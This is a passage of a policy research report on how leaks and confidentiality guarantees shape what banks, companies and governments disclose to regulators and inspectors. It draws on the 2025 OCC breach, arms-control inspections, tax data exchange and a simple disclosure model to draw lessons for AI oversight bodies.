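The OCC supervises more than 1,000 American banks. Besides accounts, its staff handle reports on banks' cyber defences, assessments of their weak points and even the contents of National Security Letters, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., Bloomberg, 2025). Investigators use these letters to demand information secretly in terrorism and espionage cases.

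In a letter to the banks' chief executives, the OCC (2025) explained that an intruder had read staff emails and attachments through a service account (an account that software uses to run automatic tasks) with administrator privileges. On 11 February 2025 Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, warned the OCC that the account was interacting with them in an unusual way. The OCC confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised. According to the trade groups' letter, the intruder had probably accessed around 148,000 emails since roughly May 2023, which means the intrusion probably went unnoticed for about 21 months before Microsoft detected it. Contractors ran the email system, and the OCC promised to oversee it more closely.

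Banks learned the details slowly. On 26 February the OCC announced that it had dealt with an incident affecting a limited number of accounts and saw no sign of impact on the financial sector, according to Reg Report's *‘No impact’ to financial sector from email security incident at OCC* (2025). On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident and involved highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Some banks first learned the scale of the breach from the press. The OCC's letter to chief executives is dated 14 April, 61 days after it had confirmed the intrusion, whereas the OCC and its fellow regulators require banks to report comparable incidents within 36 hours.

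In mid-April the OCC knew which messages the intruder had opened but was still reviewing their contents. It offered banks a list of the affected email domains so they could work out what they had sent. No one has shown publicly that the intruder used the material. A security consultant told Robertson and colleagues that the material could help attackers break into banks or extort money from them. The reporters could not establish who was responsible for the intrusion.

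### Which banks held back

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg. Both banks declined to comment. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, cited media reports that Bank of America had also paused some electronic sharing. Citigroup did not cut back. It was under closer supervision than its rivals because of a consent order, a formal agreement with the OCC to fix past failings. Bloomberg could not establish what Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs had done.

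Bloomberg reported the pause on 15 April, and on 9 June the trade groups wrote that firms were still reconnecting. The pause therefore lasted about eight weeks or more for some firms, though not necessarily for the banks that reporters named. None of those banks appears to have announced when it went back to normal.

The OCC tried to reassure banks. It had the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike check BankNet, its portal for banks, and its system for transferring large files. It later gave banks independent attestations for certain systems. The trade groups replied that banks had their own standards for suppliers and might break their own risk policies if the OCC made them reconnect too soon. Regulators expect banks to have such policies, and the banks were in effect treating the OCC as they would any supplier after a security failure. The trade groups also complained that some examiners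 had kept requesting files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the banks had gone too far. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, thought the banks' position was reasonable because they also owe confidentiality to others, including under contracts. Weber's description seems too strong, since the OCC said that its examiners inside the banks could still see what they needed. The banks had stopped sending copies but, as far as anyone reported, had not refused to let officials read the originals.

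That arrangement depends on having officials on site. The largest banks have examiners there most of the time, but the OCC fully examines each bank only every 12 to 18 months. If a small bank had stopped sending files between visits, the OCC could have known very little about it for a year. The agency had 2,071 examiners in September 2025 (OCC, 2026). An AI authority with a few dozen technical staff would find it much harder to replace file transfers with visits.

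This case helps show whether guarantees make firms more forthcoming because the law stayed the same. American law already gave bank examination records their own freedom-of-information exemption, and officials who leaked them risked punishment. The banks held back because they had stopped believing that the OCC could keep its promise. Their reaction is therefore good evidence that firms care about an authority's actual security. It is much weaker evidence on whether a stronger clause would have made them share more, and it suggests that a better clause could not have repaired the damage on its own.

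Citigroup's conduct also suggests that firms withhold data only when they can risk annoying the regulator. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one bank, which may have had other reasons, such as a different view of the technical risk.

### The new terms of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, 15 months after the story became public, the three main federal bank regulators (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) changed the general rules with a joint statement on "highly sensitive information". Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists as examples network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and succession plans. The bank marks what it considers highly sensitive. Examiners may then agree to read it at the bank or directly on the bank's systems,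 or to accept a summary or a redacted copy. A bank that disagrees with an examiner's decision can escalate the matter.

These are largely the terms the banks had asked for. In their June 2025 letter, the trade groups had asked for banks to keep sensitive data on their own systems and to be told of breaches within 72 hours. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the four groups, welcomed the statement for giving banks control over such data. However, Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* (2026) points out that banks still may not simply withhold what examiners request, that examiners can keep a copy with their superiors' approval, and that the statement gives banks no right they could enforce in court. The link to the OCC breach is clear, although the agencies did not name it as the reason for the statement.

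The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes a promise to notify banks within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless legal restrictions apply. According to Orrick's more detailed account, the 72 hours begin only when an agency has reason to believe that a breach occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In 2025 the OCC confirmed the intrusion on 12 February and was still working out on 14 April whose information the intruder had read, so under that wording the 72 hours might not have started for two months. Even so, neither the EU's rules nor California's SB 53 gives AI developers a similar promise.

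Some banks go further than the agencies' terms. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a set of recommended practices from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, draws on a survey of firms. For some sensitive material, certain firms offer regulators only a visit or a spoken briefing, and some decline to provide certain files at all. The published version does not show how many firms do so or whether they began before the breach.

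SIFMA recommends viewing software that the bank controls, which records every view and restricts copying. Similar software would protect an AI developer's training details well, but it would also show the developer what officials were reading, which the EU's rule on switching off logs is meant to prevent.

Other recommendations turn a real security concern into an argument for less oversight. SIFMA thinks that banks should not hand over penetration test results where a leak could cause serious harm, and should not provide succession plans at all, because the harm from a leak outweighs an examiner's need to know. Without the test results, an examiner has to take the bank's word for how the test went. The trade groups' 2025 letter also used the OCC breach to argue for fewer and simpler examinations. The groups said that firms received about 100 requests for information before an examination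 and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests. Banks had disliked duplicate requests long before the OCC was hacked, though such requests do create unnecessary copies.

A security flaw also turned up in BankNet, the OCC's dedicated portal, although moving from email to a portal had looked like the obvious repair. The OCC (2026) announced that on 25 February 2026 a security researcher, acting under its rules for reporting flaws, told it that he had found a way into BankNet and related systems. It fixed the flaw the next day and shut banks out of the systems while it investigated. After reviewing months of logs, the OCC (2026) said that nobody except the researcher had got in and that no data had left. This time it told the public almost at once. But BankNet was one of the systems that outside specialists had set out to check after the email breach,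 so either they missed the flaw or it was introduced later.

### Who could have stopped filing

The banks' pause is the only clear case here of companies sending an authority less information after a breach. In most of the other cases, companies had little choice about sending it.

| Breach | Could companies lawfully stop reporting? | Known reaction |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2018 and 2019 | No, where national law requires declarations | None |
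| SEC filing system, 2016 | No, while their shares were listed | Kept filing; the SEC postponed some fund reports |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Only by giving up sales in the EU | Kept filing |
| Chemical plants' portal, 2024 | Yes, because the duty had lapsed in 2023 | Impossible to separate from the end of the programme |
| OCC, 2025 | No, but they could let examiners read files on site | At least three large banks reportedly paused some electronic sharing |

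Continued filings to the SEC and the medicines agency do not show that companies were unconcerned about the breaches, because their reports may have become vaguer. Nobody seems to have compared the detail in filings before and after the breaches. The banks' reaction to the OCC breach was visible partly because they could legally change how they sent information to the agency, and partly because a few people talked to reporters.

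AI developers in a voluntary scheme are freer to withdraw after a breach than the banks were. A developer that gives the US government early access to a model under Executive Order 14409 could end the arrangement, and officials would have no examiners already working inside the company to rely on instead. Governments can also stop sharing data with each other, as some did after hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019.

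The known breaches are not a representative sample. Many are American, partly because American agencies must tell Congress about major incidents, while many other governments and international bodies have no comparable public duty. Undetected thefts are also missing, as they are from the OPCW's clean record. Quiet copying by an intelligence service is much harder to learn about than a theft that ends in a criminal trial or a dump of documents online. These cases can show how files escape and how some firms respond, but not how often authorities lose files or whether AI regulators would do better or worse than banking regulators.

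There is no well-known case of an AI developer's confidential files leaking from an authority. Few authorities have held such files for long, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of their security. Bank regulators come closest to holding similar material, because the records they request include banks' AI models, the data behind them and validation tests, according to SIFMA. It is not publicly known whether the stolen emails contained any of this.

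## When states have refused, limited or agreed to share company data

After the email breach at the OCC, American banks could stop sending files but still had to let examiners read them. Governments have more freedom, since they can refuse to join a treaty, set conditions before they join, or stop sending data to a partner they no longer trust. They often say they are protecting their companies' secrets, but outsiders find this hard to check because a government with something else to hide would give the same reason.

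If a government refuses to share company data but cooperates once others offer to protect the secrets better, concern for those secrets was probably a reason for its refusal. That concern probably mattered less if the government says that no protection would be enough, or breaks off for reasons unconnected to any leak. Cooperation after such an offer is not conclusive, since a government may also give way because somebody has threatened it.

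### An inspection treaty for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty, to fill that gap. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, produced a compromise text in March 2001. Under it, each state would declare every year the laboratories and plants that would be most useful for making weapons. A new international body would visit some of them at random, send teams to clear up doubts about declarations, and investigate accusations of cheating.

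The random visits worried drug companies most, although there would have been few of them. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, calculated that a state would receive at most seven a year, each by no more than four people for no more than two days. They assumed that states would declare 2,500 sites in all and that visitors would reach about 3.6 per cent of them each year:

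- 2,500 × 0.036 = 90 visits a year worldwide
- 1 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 28 years between random visits to an average site

Even one short visit could be expensive if it went wrong. According to a 1999 foreign relations bill in Congress, a single bacterial strain can represent a large part of a company's investment. A strain resembles model weights in that anyone who takes a sample can grow more of it.

The industry supported parts of the protocol. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues wrote *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (2016, first published in August 2000) for two groups that disagreed about the visits. PhRMA, the main American trade body for drug companies, supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheating, but opposed the other visits because it thought their value did not justify the risk to companies' secrets and reputations. The Federation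 of American Scientists, which campaigns for arms control, thought the treaty would not work without those visits.

The two groups nevertheless agreed on what American law should guarantee. Plant managers, not the government, would decide what visitors could see. Companies could comment on proposed inspectors, and no declaration about their sites could go abroad without their approval. Chemical companies have no such veto over their declarations. Klotz and colleagues expected industry to support the protocol more if these guarantees became law before ratification, which suggests that PhRMA was at least partly bargaining.

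### The American refusal

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told delegates at the Geneva talks that the United States would not accept the text, even with changes. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had just spoken in favour of using it as the basis for a final agreement.

The U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gave several reasons for rejecting the draft protocol. Thousands of American sites, and perhaps tens of thousands, could in principle make biological weapons, and the list changed constantly, so no declaration could be complete. Declarations and visits could expose American research into defences against biological attack. The text did not meet conditions that the Senate was likely to set for ratification, and some countries wanted to use the treaty to end export controls.

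Mahley also described the risk to companies. A plant's total capacity can show competitors how large and profitable a market is, and the arrangement of equipment can show them how a company became more efficient than its rivals. Because such ordinary features can be revealing, a company would have to hide a great deal, and visitors might still work out what it had hidden. Hiding so much would also make the company look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could spread suspicions that the company could refute only by disclosing more.

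His argument that the visits were both too weak and too dangerous is consistent if biology cannot be inspected. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide useful or complete information. On that view, the visits had no benefit, so no risk to a company was justified.

Washington had some reason for concern. According to Mahley, one delegation in Geneva had argued that only "a few advanced countries" cared about companies' secrets, and had asked for every reference to those secrets to be removed from the treaty. Frontier AI companies are concentrated in even fewer countries, so most members of an AI treaty would have no such companies to protect.

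### Did other motives weigh more?

Critics thought the government was using the drug companies' objections to conceal its own. In *Allergic Reaction*, a summer 2001 article, Rosenberg argued that officials had encouraged industry's complaints and used them as "a shield for unstated government policy concerns". She thought the real motive was ideological, and that the new Bush administration disliked arms control treaties because they could not provide perfect security. Rosenberg was a leading advocate of the protocol and co-wrote the joint article with PhRMA, so she was not neutral, but much of her evidence is a matter of record.

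In July 2001 Mahley rejected the protocol partly because it would not improve verification and would put companies at risk. Those reasons fit awkwardly with his earlier statements. In September 2000 he had told Congress that chemical inspections had not exposed companies' secrets, and that he was confident companies would be equally well protected in biology by the time a protocol took effect. He had also said that the protocol was meant to make suspicious activity more visible and would never prove that a country was complying.

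The text also contained many protections the United States had asked for. Rosenberg noted that visitors could not take samples on routine visits, that the host controlled access, and that declarations did not have to include confidential information. American negotiators had narrowed the list of sites states would declare, and then objected that the list was too narrow. Pearson and colleagues compared the proposed burden with the roughly 22,000 inspections a year that the US Food and Drug Administration already carried out.

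Other governments had also run trial visits, and Rosenberg counted 12. Half involved more than one country or foreign observers, and all led to the conclusion that hosts could protect confidential information. The United States reported no trials of its own. However, governments ran these trials on their own territory. A trial with a team that respects a company's secrets proves less than the one at Monsanto's plant in Louisiana, where a team member was assigned to steal them.

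Some contemporaries did blame industry. *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001), in the trade publication BioCentury, reported that fear of industrial espionage had prompted the withdrawal, although it gave the date as August instead of July. Rosenberg wrote at the time that drug and biotechnology associations were avoiding any public position on Tóth's text. If she was right, companies had concerns about the protocol but were not leading the campaign against it in its last months.

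Biodefence probably mattered more than the drug industry's intellectual property. When a spokesman for the U.S. State Department (2001) listed the risks on the day of the refusal, he put biodefence first of the two. On 4 September *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had built a small plant for producing biological agents and a model of a biological bomb, and planned to make a new strain of anthrax. Brugger explained in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, but that the disclosures raised doubts about whether these projects stayed within it. A government running such projects had its own reasons for keeping foreign visitors away, and the timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

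The United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty four years before it refused the biological weapons protocol, although Klotz and colleagues described the two sets of managed-access rules as nearly identical. It had added conditions to the chemical treaty, such as a ban on sending samples abroad. The different outcomes therefore seem to have depended less on the secrecy rules than on how far officials believed inspections could work, who held office and what the government itself wanted to hide. Mahley said that "no modification" of the protocol's methods would let them achieve their objectives, which means that a better confidentiality clause could not have saved it. Confidentiality concerns made the refusal easier to defend, and they would have mattered more if officials had seen any benefit in the protocol to weigh against them.

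### What nuclear inspectors may see and tell

States have accepted foreign nuclear inspectors under limits on what the inspectors may disclose. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the 1972 model for the agreements that countries without nuclear weapons sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under this model, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person except its Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, and staff who need particular information for their work. Even they may receive it only as far as the IAEA needs to do its job.

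The chemical treaty entitles members to see each other's declarations, whereas under the nuclear rules most states have to accept the inspectors' conclusion without seeing the file behind it. An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear rules would keep one country's company records from its rivals, but it would depend on the rivals trusting the inspectors. The draft superintelligence agreement gives the American and Chinese governments all the information because its drafters doubted that the two governments would trust the inspectors.

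The model agreement also limits what information leaves the country. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can ask the inspectors to study the design on its own premises. The IAEA then does not need a copy, as long as its inspectors can come back and look again.

In the United States, companies can ask for the same treatment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weighs the owner's competitive position against the country's commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. A document withheld from the public may still be shared with the inspectors. If the NRC refuses a request, the company receives the reasons and at least ten days' notice before the document goes abroad, which gives it a short time to object. The EU's AI rules require no such notice when the Commission sends a developer's file to a foreign regulator.

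States must consent to each inspector. A state that keeps rejecting candidates until inspections become difficult must explain itself to the Board. This requirement stops states from using their right of refusal to block inspections.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for a further agreement, the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Its Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, prevent the spread of dangerous know-how, or meet safety and security requirements. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to give credible assurance that nothing illegal is happening. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, including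 procedures for suspected breaches, and the Board reviews that system periodically.

The nuclear-weapon states have accepted additional protocols on easier terms. The UK government (2018) signed one whose preamble again stresses protecting commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The American version lets the government exclude anything of direct national security significance, so the United States was ready to open companies to managed inspections while keeping an absolute exemption for its own secrets.

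### Centrifuges behind panels

Uranium enrichment put these rules under the greatest strain. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Centrifuges separate the types by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and operators pipe many centrifuges together to form a cascade. Changing the piping can allow centrifuges built to make reactor fuel to make bomb material.

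A centrifuge's design is both a commercial secret and a security risk. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to develop its nuclear weapons. Centrifuge operators had a strong case for keeping inspectors, some of them from competing countries, away from the machines.

In 1980 six countries with centrifuge programmes or an interest in the technology, Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany, began discussions known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body, also took part. One option was to keep inspectors outside the cascade halls and measure only what entered and left the plant. Suppose that an operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, and produces fuel at 4 per cent and waste at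 0.3 per cent. The amount of fuel follows from the fact that no uranium-235 can disappear:

1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) ≈ 111 kg

The plant should therefore produce about 111 kg of fuel and 889 kg of waste. An inspector can check this by weighing and sampling the containers, without seeing a centrifuge. But the calculation doesn't cover uranium that the operator brings in secretly, or machines that somebody has re-piped to make bomb material from it.

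The countries settled on a compromise in 1983. Inspectors could enter the cascade halls a limited number of times a year, normally within two hours of asking. They could follow agreed routes and look for changes in the piping, but could not examine the inside of a machine. This arrangement, called limited-frequency unannounced access, met the inspectors' need because a plant's piping is better evidence of a switch to bomb material than the shape of its rotors. Confidentiality had clearly been a real obstacle, since the operators opened their halls once the most valuable details were safe. Agreement was also easier because several governments in the talks had similar secrets and similar reasons to watch each other.

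Brazil tested the compromise in 2004, when it was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It had hidden the centrifuges behind panels, saying this protected an efficient Brazilian design. The IAEA wanted a better view, partly because special treatment for Brazil would make it harder to insist on access in countries such as Iran. Some foreign experts suspected the panels hid something more embarrassing, such as parts copied from a European design.

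The two sides reached an understanding that autumn. Brazil kept the machines hidden but let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and connections, and the plant opened in 2006. Brazil's cooperation suggests that it mainly wanted to protect the machines. The panels could still have been hiding a copied design, but the inspectors did not need to resolve that question because their task was to detect bomb material.

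Brazil never signed an additional protocol, mainly because of concerns about equal treatment rather than secrecy. Its officials have objected to taking on extra obligations while countries with nuclear weapons keep their weapons.

### Iran's accusations against the inspectors

In June 2025 Iranian media reported that the country's intelligence services had obtained Israeli documents showing that the IAEA had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel. Assassins had killed several Iranian scientists since 2010. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, denied that the agency had worked with Israel. A few days before the reports, the IAEA had told its Board that Iran had obtained and analysed some of the agency's confidential documents. Neither side published evidence in 2025 that would let outsiders verify its claims.

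On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the safety of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists was guaranteed.

The order of events suggests that Iran made its decision because of the Board's vote and the bombing, and used the leak allegation mostly to justify it. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures. Iran declared that agreement void in November after the Board passed another critical resolution, although nobody had reported a new leak.

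Iran's fear was still reasonable. After the attacks, a report on where it stored its enriched uranium could have helped an attacker choose the next targets. The IAEA's confidential quarterly reports on Iran have regularly reached journalists within hours of going to the Board, so Iran could show that information leaked without proving that any inspector was a spy.

Inspections have also been used as cover for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had weapons programmes to hide and used accusations of spying as a pretext for obstructing the inspectors, but some of those accusations were true.

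### Tax records after the Bulgarian hack

Tax authorities exchange far more confidential data than arms inspectors do, and they have a working system for cutting off partners that handle it carelessly. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks in more than 100 countries and territories report foreign residents' accounts to the local tax authority, which sends the data each year to the tax authority where the owner lives.

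A country must pass an assessment before it can receive data. The Global Forum, an international body for tax cooperation hosted by the OECD, sends experts from other tax authorities to examine the country's secrecy laws, its information security and its procedures for punishing leaks. A country that falls short still has to send data but does not receive any. A tax authority must immediately report a breach to the system's secretariat, which tells the other participants. They can suspend exchange over a serious failure.

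Corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million report their income, profit, tax and staff in each country to their home tax authority, which shares the reports with tax authorities in other countries. Receiving countries must keep the reports confidential and use them mainly to decide which companies to examine more closely. If a local tax office recalculates a company's tax bill from a report alone, its government has agreed to give up that claim in talks with other tax authorities. This limit on use is unusually strong because an official gains nothing by ignoring it.

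Hackers can still steal data from a country that has passed the assessment, as happened in Bulgaria. It had exchanged data since 2017, and in July 2019 journalists received links to files that hackers had stolen from its National Revenue Agency. The theft affected more than five million people in a country of about seven million, and the files reportedly included data from foreign tax authorities. Partner governments reportedly stopped their automatic exchanges with Bulgaria. The exchanges resumed after Bulgaria had repaired its systems and outside experts had reviewed the work.

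Confidentiality drove the decision more clearly in this case than in the others here, because exchange stopped after a breach and restarted after the repair. The partners lost nothing by withholding their own data, whereas Bulgaria lost information about its residents' foreign accounts. By contrast, if a state stopped sending data under an arms treaty, its rivals might stop too, and it would then know less about their weapons.

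The affected people could sue under data-protection law, a remedy that companies usually lack. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Bulgarian agency, that fear of misuse can count as damage under that law and that the agency has to prove its security was adequate. The law protects only personal data, so it would not help a developer whose training methods leaked.

### Trade secrets between medicines regulators

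Medicines regulators have gone furthest in sharing companies' secrets. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could give foreign regulators some confidential commercial information, but it generally needed the owner's consent to share a trade secret such as a manufacturing process, so inspectors abroad often received reports without their most useful passages.

In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with a foreign government without asking the company, but only after the agency certifies that the government has the legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them. The two sides must also sign an agreement in which the recipient promises not to disclose the material without the company's permission, except in certain public health emergencies.

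The law also limits what the FDA can send. The agency may share information from a factory inspection if it reasonably believes that the foreign government could obtain the same information itself, and the recipient may use it only for civil regulation. The agency may share other trade secrets when it has reason to think that a drug could cause death or serious harm. The company loses little under the inspection rule, since it would have to show foreign inspectors the same records if they came to the factory.

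In August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency agreed on a confidentiality commitment. The FDA formally recognised that its EU counterparts could protect trade secrets, and it began to share full inspection reports. Under the FDA's standard terms, recipients must not make the material public, must tell the FDA if a court or parliament demands it, and must use legal means to resist disclosure. Article 78 of the EU AI Act does not specify any of these steps for transfers abroad.

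The FDA and the EU wanted the arrangement because they were both inspecting the same factories. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectors of every EU country, after assessing each country separately. There is no public sign that the FDA stopped sharing data after hackers stole vaccine files from the European Medicines Agency in 2020, although withdrawing during a pandemic would have harmed both sides.

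Confidentiality law was a barrier here, and removing it led to more sharing. But the partners were allies with similar laws, and a factory report from one gave the other no military advantage. The FDA's law also requires the recipient to already have power over the company. A foreign AI institute that tests models only by invitation would not meet that condition.

### China's approval rule

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The authorities decide on foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and may lose their licences in serious cases.

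If the AI Office demanded training records stored in China from a Chinese developer that sells its model in Europe, the developer might therefore face an EU fine for withholding them or a Chinese fine for sending them. It is unclear whether every AI regulator would count as a law enforcement body, but a cautious company would ask Beijing for approval first. The rule would also let Beijing help a company resist an inconvenient request or stop a company from complying voluntarily.

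Like China, France restricts the transfer of commercial information for foreign legal proceedings, under a law dating from 1968. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the French law did not prevent American courts from ordering companies to produce evidence. Such laws protect companies less than they appear to, because foreign authorities can still punish a company that obeys them.

A dispute over auditors suggests how China applies its secrecy rules under pressure. For more than a decade, China refused to let an American oversight board freely inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets and national sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban American trading in shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022. The board's staff worked in Hong Kong and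 could see complete audit files, including some sensitive details that they could read but not copy. That December the board announced that it had full access for the first time.

China was evidently willing to negotiate over its secrecy claims once refusal threatened the companies' access to American investors. It also secured an inspection location and method that reduced what could leave its control, so the claims had some substance. An AI regulator could offer similar terms, but it would need similar leverage, and few regulators control a market that a Chinese developer cannot do without.

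### Telling a real concern from a pretext

The table compares what each government could have had in return for cooperating with what it did.

| Case | Protection on offer | What the government did | Part that confidentiality played |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, biological protocol, 2001 | Managed access and few random visits | Refused, and ruled out any revision | A real cost, but not decisive |
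| Centrifuge states, 1983 | Limited visits on agreed routes | Opened the halls | The main obstacle |
| Brazil, 2004 | Machines stay hidden, pipes visible | Accepted inspection | The main obstacle, perhaps with other motives |
| Bulgaria's tax partners, 2019 | Repairs and an outside review | Reportedly stopped, then resumed | Decisive |
| FDA and EU regulators, 2017 | Certified ability to protect secrets | Shared full reports | The main obstacle |
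| China, audit files, 2022 | Work in Hong Kong, some details read-only | Accepted under threat of delisting | Partly real, partly a bargaining position |
| Iran, 2025 | New inspection procedures | Withdrew after a Board resolution | Mostly a justification |

Governments that want to cheat can use the same protections as honest ones. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* argued that a country running a weapons programme would declare the relevant rooms and papers confidential. Mahley conceded that some of the conditions the United States wanted could allow abuse, but he thought any abuse would be obvious to an objective observer. He seems to have been too optimistic, since experts who looked at the same evidence disagreed about what Brazil's panels were hiding.

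Nuclear inspection rules let a state hide a machine, but if the IAEA cannot give credible assurance of compliance without seeing more, the state has to offer another way to provide it. The biological protocol contained a similar duty but required only that the state make every reasonable effort. This duty suits centrifuges better than unreleased AI models, because inspectors don't need to see a centrifuge's secrets but may need to see a model's. A government that refuses to show a model could be protecting a company, a weapon or both, and inspectors could not find out which by offering it a better confidentiality clause.

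## Models and statistical studies of confidentiality and disclosure

Case histories show what companies and governments did, but seldom what they would have done under different secrecy rules. Researchers have tried to estimate this by modeling what a company or state gains and loses by handing over information, and by comparing many decisions made before and after a rule changed. The models are easy to apply to AI, but the data come from other fields, and most concern secrets far less valuable than model weights.

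### A company's sum

Suppose a law requires a developer to give an authority a file, and the developer can either comply fully or quietly leave something out. If it complies, the file may leak, and if it holds back, the authority may catch it. Economists have analysed lawbreaking in this way since Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will disclose fully when:

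p × L < q × F

A company will disclose its data if p × L is no more than q × F. Here p is the extra chance of a leak because the authority has the file, L is what the company would lose in a leak, q is the chance that the authority catches a company withholding, and F is the penalty. Dividing both sides by L shows that the highest p the company will accept is q × F ÷ L.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer risks a fine of $600 million, which is 3 per cent of $20 billion in annual revenue (3 per cent is the AI Act's usual ceiling for model providers). The authority catches one withholder in five, so withholding costs $120 million on average. The developer has a training method worth $2 billion to it and model weights worth $50 billion:

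- Expected penalty: 0.20 × $600 million = $120 million
- Training method: $120 million ÷ $2 billion = 6 per cent
- Weights: $120 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.24 per cent

The developer will hand over the method if the leak risk is under 6 per cent, but the weights only if it is under 0.24 per cent. Between these limits, the same fine is enough to make the developer disclose the method but not the weights. Catching more developers who withhold information, or repaying part of the loss from a leak, raises both limits.

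| Invented change | Highest acceptable leak risk, $2 billion method | Highest acceptable leak risk, $50 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.24% |
| Authority catches 40% of withholders | 12% | 0.48% |
| A fund repays half of every loss | 12% | 0.48% |
| Both | 24% | 0.96% |

Better security lowers the leak risk itself and leaves the limit unchanged. If the authority cut its leak risk from 8 per cent to 4 per cent, the developer would start handing over the method but would still withhold the weights.

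Compensation has less effect than the table implies if companies must prove who leaked the secret. If investigators traced one leak in four, a fund that repaid the whole loss in those cases would raise the limit for the method only from 6 to 8 per cent.

The leak risk also builds up for as long as the authority keeps the file. To stay under 0.24 per cent over five years, an authority would have to keep the risk to about 0.048 per cent a year, or one leak in roughly 2,080 years of storing one file. It could hardly prove this, because by a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes about three times as many years without a leak, or some 6,200. An authority with ten such files would still need more than 600 years. This is a strong reason to test weights where they are instead of collecting them.

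The formula leaves out at least two things that matter. A complete file may show that the company broke a rule, and this gives it a reason to withhold that has nothing to do with leaks. Disclosure can also bring benefits, such as access to a market or early warning of an attack. With C for the cost of what the file reveals about the company's own conduct, and B for the benefits, the condition becomes:

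p × L + C < q × F + B

In a voluntary scheme F is zero, so the benefits alone have to outweigh the left side. Under a law that can close a market, a developer can lose more than the amount of a fine. If the developer in the example risked losing $5 billion of European profit instead of $600 million, the limit for the weights would rise to 2 per cent.

No company can estimate these numbers with much confidence, and managers don't always decide by calculation. The American banks that held back files in 2025 did roughly what the formula predicts, since only their estimate of the leak risk had changed. The formula is most useful for sorting the evidence, because each group of studies covers a different part of the formula.

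### What companies hide from their competitors

Researchers know most about L, the loss when a rival learns something, which accounting scholars call the proprietary cost of disclosure. Listed companies decide every year how much to tell investors, and their competitors read the same documents.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Nearly three-fifths agreed that the risk of giving away company secrets was an important barrier to more voluntary disclosure. Executives may find this reason more respectable than embarrassment, so it also helps to look at what companies do.

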